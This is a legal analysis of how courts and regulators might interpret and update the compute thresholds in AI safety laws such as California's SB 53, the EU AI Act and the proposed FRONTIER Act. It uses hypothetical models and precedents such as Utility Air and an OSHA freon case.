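Like the hotel companies, Model B's developer is trying to use a broad standard to avoid a specific requirement. If it succeeded, any company that considered its model safe could ignore the list. *RadLAX* relied on a 1932 bankruptcy case with a similar problem. Congress had set detailed rules for arresting bankrupt people who were about to leave the district to avoid questioning. The Court held that judges could not bypass those rules through their general power to issue necessary orders. Likewise, a general reference to proportional care does not excuse Model B's developer from filing its documents.

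### When the duty stops at the threshold

If a risk duty covers only models above a statutory threshold, a model below the threshold has no risk duty that could conflict with its exclusion. The duties to assess and mitigate catastrophic risk in the California, New York and Illinois laws follow this pattern. A court that looked only at those laws would find no risk duty for Model A, so there would be no conflict to resolve with the specific-over-general canon.

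The canon could still matter for models in N, where a detailed rule and a broad one may both apply. Drafters can avoid the question by stating in the text which rule prevails. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but makes this deadline "subject to" a paragraph that requires disclosure within 24 hours if people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The shorter deadline therefore applies in those emergencies without any need for the canon.

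A free-standing duty extends R beyond N, so disputes like the one over Model A become possible. It can also create a true contradiction for models above the threshold. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from the documents they publish under the act. Suppose another state law required every technology company to publish its safety documents without omissions. SB 53 would specifically permit Model D's developer, whose model is above 10^26 operations, to redact trade secrets, while the general law would prohibit it. Under the canon, a court would ordinarily treat the permission as an exception to the general law. In California, however, an opponent could answer that SB 53 does not relieve the developer of duties under other laws, which might include the duty to publish its safety documents in full.

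## Can a law's purpose, its silences or its penalties change the reading?

The specific-over-general canon is unlikely to free Model A's developer from a duty of care, but the developer has other arguments. It can argue that by naming models above 10^26 operations, California chose not to regulate smaller ones. The state can reply that SB 53 is meant to guard against the kind of catastrophe Model A might cause. The developer can object that nobody should be penalized for breaking a rule the statute did not spell out. None of these arguments can change the 10^26 threshold, although the law's purpose may affect which operations count toward it.

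### Silence about smaller models

The developer's first argument relies on the canon *expressio unius est exclusio alterius*, which means that mentioning one thing excludes others. A hotel sign reading "Dogs and cats welcome" suggests that other animals are not. The Congressional Research Service's *Canons of Construction* (2025) gives the example of a statute that lists specific grounds for liability, which may imply that there is no liability on any other ground.

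Courts draw this inference most readily from a closed list of similar things. In *Leatherman v. Tarrant County* (1993), homeowners sued local authorities in Texas over police searches, and the authorities argued that the complaint lacked detail. The federal rules of procedure require detailed allegations for two kinds of claim, fraud and mistake. From this, the US Supreme Court unanimously inferred that the rules do not require them for civil-rights claims against local governments.

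The Court refused to draw the inference in *Chevron U.S.A. v. Echazabal* (2002). An oil company had turned down a worker because chemicals at its refinery might worsen his liver condition. Disability law let employers reject people who would endanger others in the workplace, and the worker argued that this meant they couldn't reject him for endangering only himself. The Court unanimously upheld a regulation that covered both kinds of danger. The statute said that an employer's standards "may include" a rule about endangering others, which sounds like an example, and nothing showed that Congress had considered dangers to oneself and chosen to omit them. In *Howard Jarvis Taxpayers Association v. Padilla* (2016), the California Supreme Court similarly looked for a specific list, or a seemingly comprehensive treatment of the subject, before treating an omission as deliberate.

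SB 53 plainly does not cover Model A, so the developer needs the canon only to argue that other law does not apply to the model either. The canon is weak support for that argument, because a definition containing one number is not a list of the situations in which AI developers must take care. Courts also sometimes ask whether a legislature "knew how" to write the rule that a party claims to find in its silence. California's legislature knew how to displace other law, because SB 53, in the text AGORA reproduces, overrides local rules adopted since January 1, 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The act has no similar sentence about negligence law or models below the threshold.

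Negative implication is a much stronger argument when applied to SB 53's penalty section. The section penalizes a large frontier developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Because this is a closed list of related breaches that omits carelessness, a court would almost certainly infer that the attorney general cannot seek an SB 53 penalty for carelessness alone, even from Model D's developer, whose model is above the threshold.

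### Purpose and the findings in SB 53

A state lawyer trying to bring Model A under SB 53 would start with the instruction to construe the act liberally. The act's findings mention hacking with AI, biological attacks and loss of control, and due care in proportion to the foreseeable risks. The lawyer would argue that a court serves these aims by treating a dangerous model as a frontier model, even if its developer used slightly too few operations to meet the threshold.

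The findings are in the first section of SB 53. The legislature enacted that section but did not place it in any of the state's codes. California courts treat such uncodified sections as part of the law but give them limited effect. In *People v. Canty* (2004), a driver convicted of transporting methamphetamine and of driving under the influence of a drug sought treatment instead of jail under a voter-approved measure. The California Supreme Court ruled against the driver and said that uncodified statements of purpose can help a court interpret a statute, but cannot create rights or widen the statute's scope.

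Under that approach, a judge can use the findings to choose between two plausible meanings of an unclear phrase. "Greater than 10^26" has only one plausible meaning, and 8 × 10^25 does not satisfy it. The sentence about due care is also a poor basis for a new duty, because it describes something legislators hoped for in addition to the transparency they required.

The developer's best reply is that the legislature knew the threshold would leave gaps and expected to fill them itself later. Its findings say that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day require "additional legislation". A court that filled a gap now would be taking over a task the legislature had reserved for itself.

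This reply fits Model C less well than some other models. Its developer has more than $500 million in revenue and the model matches the best, so the developer is neither small nor behind the frontier. The state could argue that legislators never considered such an efficient model. That may well be true, but it would show only an oversight. The act directs officials to recommend new definitions to the legislature and gives courts no power to substitute a better number.

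The governor vetoed SB 1047, which contained a duty of reasonable care, and SB 53 then left that duty out. This omission also makes a judge less likely to read a duty of care into the findings. It is weaker evidence because the legislature had voted for the duty and only the governor had refused it. Even if SB 1047 had become law, it would not have covered Model A.

Purpose matters more when the parties disagree about how to count. Suppose Model A's developer used another 3 × 10^25 operations to generate private training text. If those operations count, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, and Model A is a frontier model. Under SB 53, the quantity "shall include" computing for the original training run and for later modifications, but the act does not mention text generation. The developer would argue that text generation therefore does not count. The state would answer that "include" introduces examples,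 as in *Echazabal*, and that a liberal reading should count work that made the model more capable. The state's reading is plausible, but the developer can point out that the act measures the power used "to train" a model and that the text is generated before training, so a judge could reasonably choose either reading.

### Penalties, lenity and fair notice

In a dispute this close, the developer would stress that SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Under the rule of lenity, courts resolve ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule gives people fair warning before the state punishes them, but courts usually apply it only after trying the other tools of interpretation. In a 2025 case about "ghost guns", which people assemble at home from kits, the US Supreme Court refused to apply lenity because "text, context, and structure" decided the question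 (Popkin 2025). Justice Thomas would have applied it.

SB 53's penalties are civil, and California courts are reluctant to apply strict construction to civil penalties. In *People ex rel. Lungren v. Superior Court* (1996), the attorney general had sued companies whose faucets leaked lead into tap water. Proposition 65, a measure on toxic chemicals, imposes civil penalties for releasing certain chemicals into a "source of drinking water", and the companies wanted a narrow reading of that phrase. The California Supreme Court ruled for the attorney general, explaining that strict construction generally applies to criminal statutes and that courts usually give a broad reading to civil laws that protect the public. Given this ruling and SB 53's instruction on liberal construction, the developer has little chance of winning the argument about training text through lenity.

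Fair notice is a constitutional requirement, so a state legislature cannot remove it by telling courts to read a law liberally. A law is void for vagueness if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it gives officials so little guidance that they can enforce it arbitrarily. Courts tolerate more vagueness in civil laws. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the US Supreme Court upheld an ordinance requiring a licence to sell items designed or marketed for use with illegal drugs. The Court reasoned that imprecision does less harm when the penalties are civil, and that businesses can study a law in advance or ask officials what it means.

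But civil regulators still have to give notice of what the law requires. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Court set aside sanctions against broadcasters because the regulator had tightened its policy on brief nudity and swearing after the broadcasts. Model A's developer could rely on *Fox* if a court treated its model as a frontier model simply because the model was dangerous. The developer had read the statute's numerical threshold, checked its logs and found that the model was 20 percent below it.

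A statute that openly required every AI developer to take care in proportion to the foreseeable risk would be much easier to defend. A developer would complain that it does not specify whether to delay a release, restrict some users or merely run more tests, but courts have applied standards of reasonable care for centuries despite that difficulty. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a sentencing provision that made judges imagine how risky a typical version of a crime would be, but it did not doubt laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what somebody actually did. A developer whose own tests show that its model gives expert-level help with cyberattacks knows a good deal about the actual risk. It would have a better complaint if the state penalized it over a danger that no laboratory had yet learned to test for. Published guidance, or a rule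 that penalties require a prior warning, would weaken even that complaint.

### Can anyone enforce proportionate care against Model A's developer?

SB 53's operative sections never turn the finding on due care into a duty, so nobody can enforce it as one. Only the attorney general can sue for the act's civil penalties, so customers and competitors cannot collect them.

The attorney general might try California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation for unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. An "unlawful" practice must break another law, and a legislative finding is not a law that a company can break. "Unfair" is broader, but California courts have not settled what it means outside disputes between competitors. An injured person can sue for negligence, but normally only after the attack, to recover compensation. If the attorney general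 learned of Model A's abilities before anyone misused them, the state would have no clear way to demand better safeguards.

### Do canons predict what courts decide?

In 1950 the law professor Karl Llewellyn published a list that paired canons of interpretation with their opposites. One pair set the canon that mentioning one thing excludes others against the principle that a statute may mention some cases only as examples. In the dispute over training text, Model A's developer would cite the first and the state would cite the second. According to *Late-Stage Textualism* (Doerfler, 2022), Llewellyn's attack on the canons led a generation of legal thinkers to regard them mostly as a pretext for results that judges wanted anyway.

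One reply is that many of these pairs of canons state a rule and its exception, and context shows which applies. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a phrase at the end of a list, which modifies the whole list under one canon and only the last item under another. Punctuation, the structure of the statute and the similarity of the items help a judge decide. Chen (2025) compares canons to proverbs, which can be useful even when they conflict, as "many hands make light work" and "too many cooks spoil the broth" do.

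The reply shows that canons can be reasonable, but it leaves judges a lot of choice. Justice Scalia and the writer Bryan Garner proposed 57 valid canons to make decisions more predictable. Eskridge (2016), in *The New Textualism and Normative Canons*, objects that as many as 12 to 15 of them will be relevant to any difficult case and will support different readings.

In *United States v. Hayes* (2009), the US Supreme Court considered whether a federal gun ban for people convicted of a "misdemeanor crime of domestic violence" covered a man convicted under a general battery law of hitting his wife. The majority cited four canons for applying the ban, and the dissenters cited three against it. Kimble (2021), in *The Value of Intuition in Judging*, asked readers to rate the arguments. The majority's appeal to the statute's obvious purpose received as many points as all the textual arguments combined.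 Opinions like *Hayes* make it hard to tell whether the canons led the justices to their conclusion or supported one they had already reached.

Krishnakumar (2016), in *Dueling Canons*, looked for Roberts Court cases in which the majority and the dissent used the same interpretive tool to support opposite results. The justices often did this with the meaning of the text. They did it far less often with dictionaries and language canons, about as often as with legislative history and purpose. These results undermine a long-standing criticism by textualists, who give priority to a statute's words, that purpose and legislative history are easier to manipulate. Canons also did not seem to stop justices from voting in line with their ideology.

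Krishnakumar's 2015 draft describes such duels as "relatively infrequent", but this is weak evidence that canons usually point one way. A dissenter can ignore a canon that the majority cites, and the study would not count that as a duel. The study also offers little evidence about easy cases, since parties often settle those before they reach the Supreme Court. Lenity and similar policy-based canons have even less influence. *Reconsidering Substantive Canons*, which covers 296 cases from the same Court, finds that the justices rarely invoked them and seldom relied on them to decide the outcome.

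Another way to test canons is to ask the people who write statutes. For *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, Gluck and Bressman (2013) interviewed 137 congressional staff members in 2011 and 2012, asking each the same 171 questions. Almost all were lawyers with drafting duties, including 28 from the two chambers' nonpartisan drafting offices. The group was almost evenly divided between the parties and between the House and the Senate.

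| Canon | What it assumes | What the drafters said |
|---|---|---|
| Negative implication | A list excludes what it omits | About 33% said this is always or often true; 10% said it rarely or never is |
| No redundancy | Each word adds something | 62% knew the rule by name; 18% said it rarely applies and 45% said it only sometimes does |
| Related terms | Items in a list have something in common | 71% said this is always or often true; 85% did not know its Latin name, *noscitur a sociis* |
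| Dictionary meaning | Drafters use words as dictionaries define them | 15% said drafters always or often use dictionaries |
| Lenity | Doubt in a criminal law favours the defendant | Of 65 who had worked on criminal laws, 35% knew it by name |

The figure understates support for negative implication, because most of the other drafters said they add a word such as "including" when a list is incomplete. That habit helps the state in the dispute over training text, where SB 53 says "shall include".

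Legislatures sometimes write redundant words or clauses on purpose, for political reasons. Drafters of one bill covering "medical service providers" had to add "hospitals" because interested groups wanted to see the word. A court that assumes every word adds something might conclude that "medical service providers" elsewhere in the same law excludes hospitals, the opposite of what the drafters wanted. Evidence of this practice weakens one of the reasons *RadLAX* gave for the specific-over-general canon, that it avoids making a specific clause redundant.

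The survey has limits as a guide to AI laws. Its participants volunteered from a pool of roughly 650 and may have been unusually interested in the subject. They also wrote federal statutes, while SB 53 is a California law. The interviewers did not ask about the specific-over-general canon, though more than one drafter brought it up unprompted.

Experiments with ordinary readers give negative implication more support than some other canons. When Chen tested four canons on over 1,500 English speakers, negative implication changed how they read ambiguous text, while the canon on related terms did not seem to. Tobia, Slocum and Nourse (*Statutory Interpretation From the Outside*, 2022) tested a wider range of canons on about 4,500 people and found that they often read rules less literally than the words alone would suggest. Such readers might sympathize with the argument that Model A belongs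 under SB 53, but they would still have to explain why a figure in the definition does not exclude it.

Judges who begin with purpose may also be more swayed by sympathy for the people in a case. In an experiment reported in *Reducing Sympathy Bias* (Katz 2026), sympathy affected participants' decisions less when they were told to follow a rule's plain meaning than when they were told to consider the legislature's intention or policy. Krishnakumar (2026) observes in *Practical Consequences in Statutory Interpretation* that textualists have long reasoned from practical consequences despite criticizing the practice. If a criminal used Model A to shut down a hospital, the hospital's lawyers would therefore have good reason to describe what happened to the patients before discussing the statute, while the developer's lawyers would have good reason to begin with the statute's threshold.

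## Who may change the number when it no longer fits the risk?

If courts cannot change the 10^26 threshold when it no longer fits the risk, a legislature or regulator must. A regulator can do so only if the legislature has delegated that power, and only in the direction the legislature allowed. The EU's legislature let the European Commission raise or lower the EU's threshold, while California's kept the decision for itself. The federal FRONTIER Act bill would let an official raise the threshold but not lower it, although better algorithms will often be a reason to lower it.

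### A regulator that rewrote a threshold

The closest American precedent is the Supreme Court's *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2014). Under the Clean Air Act, a company needs a permit to build or modify a factory or similar site that could emit 250 tons a year of "any air pollutant", or 100 tons for certain kinds of site. A separate program requires a permit to operate a site that could emit 100 tons. These numbers worked for conventional pollutants such as sulfur dioxide. Sites usually emit greenhouse gases in far larger quantities, so when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided that greenhouse gases counted too, the same numbers would have covered hotels, large shops and office buildings. The EPA projected the effects itself:

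| | Before | With greenhouse gases at the statutory thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Applications for construction permits each year | About 800 | Nearly 82,000 |
| Yearly cost of administering them | $12 million | Over $1.5 billion |
| Sites needing an operating permit | Fewer than 15,000 | About 6.1 million |
| Yearly cost of administering them | $62 million | $21 billion |

To avoid this, the EPA set a separate threshold of 100,000 tons a year for greenhouse gases, 1,000 times the lower statutory figure. It called the change a phase-in and said it might reduce the new threshold later.

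The Court held, by five votes to four, that the EPA had no power to do this. Justice Scalia explained that an agency may settle questions a statute leaves open, but may not change a precise number set by the statute. An agency short of resources "may change its own conduct, but it cannot change the law". A promise not to pursue small sites would not have solved the EPA's problem, because the act also lets private citizens sue, with penalties of up to $37,500 a day. The EPA needed its new number to make the small sites' conduct lawful, which only Congress could do.

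The Court avoided the six million permits by reading "any air pollutant" in the permit sections narrowly. In 2007 it had held that the act's general definition of "air pollutant" includes greenhouse gases, but it now held that the phrase in the permit sections need not cover everything in that definition. The EPA itself had limited the phrase to regulated pollutants in the construction program since 1978, and nobody thought that a site needed a permit to emit steam. The Court therefore excluded substances that sites emit in such large quantities that the statutory numbers could not sensibly apply to them. The thresholds stayed at 100 and 250 tons, and greenhouse gases alone no longer triggered a permit.

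Justice Breyer and three colleagues would have kept greenhouse gases covered and read an unstated exception for small sites into the act. Both sides avoided the absurd result through interpretation, but they disagreed about which words to read narrowly.

Another part of the decision bears on Model D, whose developer knows of a danger that the statutory list omits. The Court held, by seven votes to two, that if a site already needed a construction permit for its conventional pollution, the EPA could also require it to limit its greenhouse gases with the best available technology. The statute applies that duty to "each pollutant subject to regulation", and the Court saw no good reason to narrow the phrase. The government estimated that these sites produced about 83 percent of greenhouse gases from American stationary sources, compared with 3 percent for the extra sites the EPA had wanted to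 add. So a company that crosses a threshold because of one danger may owe duties about another, if the legislature worded those duties broadly enough. The state AI laws define catastrophic risk too narrowly for that argument to help much against Model D.

### Applying the case to AI thresholds

*Utility Air* does not bind state courts when they interpret state law, but California's Government Code also invalidates regulations that conflict with the statute they implement. If New York's new AI office used its rulemaking power to lower the threshold from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25 to cover Model A, it would probably lose in court.

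The Court's narrow reading of "any air pollutant" could be useful in one AI dispute. Suppose a company publishes a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, and 5,000 hobbyists each slightly improve a downloaded copy. If SB 53 counted the original run toward each hobbyist's total, all 5,000 would be frontier developers and would have to publish a report with each new model. A court could avoid this by counting only the operations each hobbyist used, which would leave the threshold unchanged and limit the law to the kind of developer it was written for.

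This method cannot help the state reach Model A, because a narrower reading only removes things from a statute's scope. Model B's developer wants to be removed, but can't point to consequences like those the EPA described. Epoch AI's central projection is 235 models above 10^26 by 2030, far fewer than 6.1 million sites.

California's attorney general could also choose not to sue Model B's developer. Since nobody else can sue for SB 53's penalties, this would work better than it would have for the EPA, although the next attorney general might decide differently.

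### Deference after *Loper Bright*

The EPA lost *Utility Air* even though federal judges at the time deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Court ended that deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now interpret federal statutes themselves, though an agency's experience may help persuade them. The decision rests on the federal Administrative Procedure Act, so it does not prevent state courts from deferring to state agencies.

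Under *Loper Bright*, a statute can still expressly give an agency a choice. If Congress authorizes an official to set a compute threshold, a court will check that the official stayed within the authorization and reasoned properly, but it will not pick the number. The official under the FRONTIER Act bill would therefore have some discretion to choose between 2 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^26. But judges would decide for themselves whether a power to "increase" the number includes a power to reduce it.

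### Absurd results and drafting mistakes

A hospital that suffered an attack planned with Model A might argue that a law against catastrophes cannot sensibly cover the harmless Model B and leave out Model A. Courts avoid absurd readings, but normally by choosing between meanings that the text allows. In *Griffin v. Oceanic Contractors* (1982), an employer had wrongly withheld $412.50 from an injured sailor's wages. A federal statute set a penalty of two days' pay for each day of delay, which came to more than $300,000. The Supreme Court held that the penalty applied to every day of delay because the text gave judges no discretion to shorten the period, and it left complaints about harsh results to Congress. Excluding a model that falls 20 percent below a threshold is a far more ordinary result, since every numerical threshold leaves something just below it.

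Courts are more willing to correct a drafting error when both the error and the intended meaning are clear. A 2005 federal statute on class actions let a party seek an appeal "not less than 7 days" after a court's order, which creates a waiting period with no deadline. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit read "less" as "more" in 2006, because Congress had plainly wanted a deadline. Two years later the Seventh Circuit refused to do the same, and in 2009 Congress rewrote the sentence. If judges can disagree about such an obvious mistake, they are unlikely to treat California's 10^26 threshold as an error. The legislature chose that number deliberately, and a court would not know what to replace it with.

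### Clauses for updating the number

| Law | Who can change the compute threshold | Direction | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The legislature, after yearly recommendations | Either | A new statute |
| EU AI Act | The Commission, by delegated act | Either | Parliament or the Council can object |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | The government, by presidential decree | Either | Limits in the act |
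| FRONTIER Act bill | An Under Secretary of Commerce, by regulation | Up only | Public comment and 180 days' notice |

California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations by January 1, 2027. Section 22757.14 requires it to consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, and to align with a federal definition where that fits the act's purposes. The department could recommend a lower number, but the threshold would not change until the legislature passed a bill. A recommendation made in January 2027 might become law that autumn and take effect in January 2028. The compute needed for a given ability would fall tenfold over that year at the central rate estimated by Anson Ho of Epoch AI.

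South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, leaves the number to a presidential decree, which set it at 10^26 operations. The government can therefore revise it without a new statute from the National Assembly. This is faster than California's procedure, but a developer planning a training run can be less sure that the number will last.

The EU AI Act also makes updating a duty. Under Article 51(3), as reproduced by the European Commission, the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds and benchmarks by delegated act when they need changing "to reflect the state of the art". Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three months.

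Article 51(3) lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as possible reasons to change the threshold, but they can justify opposite changes. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because developers can match the leading models with fewer operations, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because ordinary companies can cheaply exceed 10^25 operations. The class is meant for models as capable as the most advanced ones, so a threshold that reflects the state of the art should probably go up, with benchmarks to identify efficient models below it.

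### Will the EU raise 10^25?

*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision and a rebuttal mechanism. Article 52 already has such a mechanism, but it puts a heavy burden on the provider. The Commission planned to brief national governments in September 2025 and preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider simplification of digital rules.

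LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. In April, though, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not committed to a change. The official text of July 27 still set the threshold at 10^25. National representatives on the AI Board met on November 18. Uuk's (2026) account of the meeting in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* covers a review of technological developments and several other subjects but mentions no new threshold. The Board expects to meet next in early March 2027.

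If the Commission chose 10^26, the number of models above the threshold on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list would fall from 33 to two or three. Many providers would no longer have duties that the Commission can now enforce with fines or, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, by having a model withdrawn. Model A, at 8 × 10^25 operations, would lose its presumption, and in practice the Commission would have to designate it for the duties to apply. Bertuzzi reported that the criteria for designation remain a low priority. Raising the number without those criteria or new benchmarks would help providers of models like B and greatly widen the gap for models like A.

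Any compute threshold also depends on providers reporting their compute honestly. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil-society groups, with supporters including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, ask the EU to build the capacity to check these reports.

Forcing the Commission to act would be difficult. In 2015 Sweden won a case against it in the EU's General Court for failing to adopt delegated acts on chemicals that disrupt hormones. But the Commission had missed a deadline set in that legislation. Article 51(3) requires a change only "when necessary", so a government would first have to prove that the need had become clear.

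### The FRONTIER Act's power to increase

The bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Under section 3(f), this official "may by regulation increase" the 10^26 threshold and the money thresholds that sort developers by size. A "large" developer has had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months. For a "very large" one, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion.

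The official must set each threshold at the level "best calculated" to cover the models and developers whose activities pose catastrophic risk and to exclude the others. At least every two years, the official must decide whether an increase is warranted and publish the reasons.

An increase-only power makes sense for money, because inflation steadily reduces what a dollar figure means. Compute behaves differently. As algorithms improve, 10^26 operations produce a more capable model each year, so a threshold aimed at a fixed level of danger should fall. A threshold aimed at the leading developers should rise, because they use more compute each year. If the compute needed for a given ability shrinks by a factor of r a year, and the leaders' training compute grows by a factor of g, then after t years

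threshold for a fixed ability = 10^26 ÷ r^t

threshold for the leading developers = 10^26 × g^t

If r is 10, Ho's central estimate, and g is about 5, the recent growth rate, then in two years the fixed-ability threshold falls to 10^24 and the leading-developer threshold rises to 2.5 × 10^27. Under the bill, the official must look for danger but may only raise the threshold, which suits a law about leading developers.

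Even an official who could move the threshold both ways could not classify both models correctly, because covering Model A requires a threshold below 8 × 10^25 and leaving out Model B requires one of at least 2 × 10^26. With the power to lower the threshold, the official could at least decide which mistake was worse. Under the bill, the official could exempt Model B by raising the threshold but could never cover Model A.

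### When the evidence calls for a lower number

Suppose the official's review finds that several models like A can help with serious attacks, and that 5 × 10^25 would be the best threshold. A safety group could argue that because the official "shall set" the threshold at the best level, the official must also have the power to reduce it. The developers would answer that the only provision granting authority uses the word "increase", and that the two-yearly review covers only whether an increase is warranted. They would add that the word "increase" would have no effect if the official could also reduce the threshold.

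The developers should win. A court can give every paragraph some effect by holding that the duty governs the size of any increase, and that the official leaves the number unchanged when the best level is lower. After *Utility Air*, a judge is unlikely to let an official go below a number that Congress wrote and gave nobody the power to reduce.

The limit also looks deliberate. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, quotes him on focusing oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models. Another sponsor, Scott Franklin, wanted to cover only a "handful of companies". Sponsors with those aims would worry about a number that covers too many developers, and might not want an official to be able to add more.

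Once the official has raised the threshold, the better reading is that the official may raise it further or lower it, but not below 10^26. Suppose the official raises it to 5 × 10^26 in 2028, and by 2030 models trained with 2 × 10^26 operations have become dangerous. The power is to increase the quantity "specified" in the definition, which is 10^26. A new regulation choosing 2 × 10^26 would still be an increase over that quantity, even though it reduced the current threshold. Developers would again cite the review paragraph to argue against the reduction.

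The bill's definition of catastrophic risk, like SB 53's, covers only risks from frontier models. Under a literal reading, a model below the threshold never presents catastrophic risk, so the official could ignore all the evidence about Model A. The official could even raise the threshold to 10^30, far beyond any known training run, and report that it missed no model presenting catastrophic risk.

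A court would probably avoid this by reading "catastrophic risk" in section 3(f) as the kinds of harm on the bill's list, whatever model causes them. In *Utility Air*, the Supreme Court accepted that even a term defined in a statute can take a different meaning where the context requires it. Reading section 3(f) this way would require the official to consider models like A before raising the threshold further, but would not give the official power to lower it.

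An official who wanted a lower number would have to ask Congress. The bill requires yearly reports to Congress on safety incidents, starting in 2028, but it doesn't require anyone to recommend new definitions, as California does. The sponsors are still revising the bill, and adding "or decrease" to section 3(f) would remove most of these difficulties.

### The bill's mistaken cross-references

Section 3(f) refers to subsections (k), (l), (o) and (v) of section 2, but section 2 has only paragraphs numbered 1 to 22. Read literally, section 3(f) would let the official increase a threshold in a provision that does not exist.

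A court would almost certainly correct these cross-references. The letters k, l, o and v are the eleventh, twelfth, fifteenth and twenty-second of the alphabet, and paragraphs 11, 12, 15 and 22 define frontier developers, frontier models, large developers and very large developers. Somebody evidently changed the paragraph letters to numbers and forgot to update the references. Only one correction is plausible, and it changes no policy. The Supreme Court also treated a cross-reference as a drafting mistake in *Chickasaw Nation*.

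Under the same section, the official must consider the effect on entities subject to "sections 5 and 6". The drafters probably meant sections 4 and 5, because those contain the developers' main duties and section 6 only makes the duties cumulative. This correction is less certain but matters little, because the official can consider the effects under all three sections. Adding "decrease" beside "increase" would go beyond correcting an error, because the existing sentence works as written and the addition would give the official a new power.

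### Emergency orders

Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the danger continued. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

The Secretary could not use this power against Model A, however strong the evidence, because Model A is not a frontier model. Raising the threshold under section 3(f) would also narrow the emergency power, which depends on the same definition of a frontier model. If the official raised the threshold to 2.5 × 10^26 and somebody then discovered a serious danger in a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the Secretary could not issue an emergency order against that model.

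The bill does extend orders to some models regardless of size. Unless it provides otherwise, an order against a frontier model also applies to modified versions of that model and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, weights or internal workings. The order could therefore cover a small model distilled from a dangerous large one, but it could not cover Model C because its developer trained it from scratch.

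The extension may achieve less than it appears to, even for distilled models. An order binds the original developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts together with them. A rival that secretly collects the model's answers and trains its own copy is not acting together with the developer, so the order might apply to the copy without binding the company that made it.

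Section 8 would be the federal government's only means of restricting the development or use of frontier models because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This limit on federal power does not apply to Model A either. If another federal law gave an agency power over Model A, the agency could still use that power. For a model above the threshold, it would have to leave the emergency to the Secretary.

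## Does meeting the detailed rules satisfy the general duty?

Model D's developer has met every requirement on the statutory list, but knows that its model can talk vulnerable people into harming themselves. Model A's developer is below the threshold, so the list does not apply to it, and it claims that it therefore has no duties. American law on workplace safety, chemical accidents and negligence has dealt with similar cases of both kinds. In general, meeting a detailed rule helps a company only with the danger that the rule covers, and staying below a threshold does not remove any general duty.

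### A solvent limit in a tank factory

The US Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 imposes two duties on employers. Its general duty clause, section 5(a)(1), requires them to keep workplaces free of "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. Section 5(a)(2) requires them to follow the detailed standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issues.

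An OSHA regulation, 29 CFR 1910.5(f), treats an employer that complies with a standard as also complying with the general duty, "but only to the extent of the condition" or practice that the standard covers (eCFR, *Title 29*).

A federal appeals court examined the limits of that protection in the D.C. Circuit's *International Union v. General Dynamics Land Systems Division* (1987). General Dynamics built M-1 Abrams tanks at a plant near Detroit. Workers cleaned up leaked oil with a form of freon, sometimes pouring gallons of it into a tank and then climbing in. Its vapour is much heavier than air and can displace the oxygen in an enclosed space. OSHA's standard limited a worker's average exposure to 1,000 parts per million over an eight-hour shift:

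average exposure = concentration × minutes exposed ÷ 480

A limit on average exposure allows short periods of very high exposure. The health effects below come from *Secretary of Labor v. General Dynamics Land System Division, Inc.*, a 1991 decision in the same dispute by OSHRC, the commission that reviews OSHA's citations. The times are calculated from the formula and assume the worker has no other exposure that day.

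| Parts per million | Possible effect | Minutes allowed per shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | None apparent | 480 |
| 2,500 | Dizziness, loss of coordination | 192 |
| 50,000 | Erratic heartbeat | 9.6 |
| 100,000 | Death, above this level | 4.8 |

In September 1983 a worker, Charles Paling, poured about two gallons of freon into a tank, ventilated it and waited about 45 minutes before going back in. A colleague found him unconscious. OSHA cited his employer under both the exposure limit and the general duty clause. An administrative law judge found no proof that exposure had exceeded the limit. He also dismissed the general duty charge because a specific standard addressed the solvent, relying partly on the canon that specific provisions prevail over general ones.

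The D.C. Circuit overturned the second ruling. It held that Congress had created two separate duties and had given OSHA no power to cancel either by regulation, and that a Latin maxim could not override clear statutory text. The danger cited, brief exposure to concentrated vapour in a confined space, also differed from the one the standard addressed.

The court also considered a standard that addresses the danger but is ineffective. An employer can satisfy the general duty by following such a standard, unless the employer knows that the standard will not protect its workers. "Scienter is the key," the court wrote, using the legal term for knowledge.

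When the case returned to OSHRC, the commission upheld the general duty citation. It found that the company could have extended its confined-space training to these workers or cleaned the tanks with soap and water, as it later did. But the company had issued safety bulletins and bought ventilators, so the commission did not consider the violation willful. Eight years after the accident, it set the penalty at $900, down from the $9,000 OSHA had proposed.

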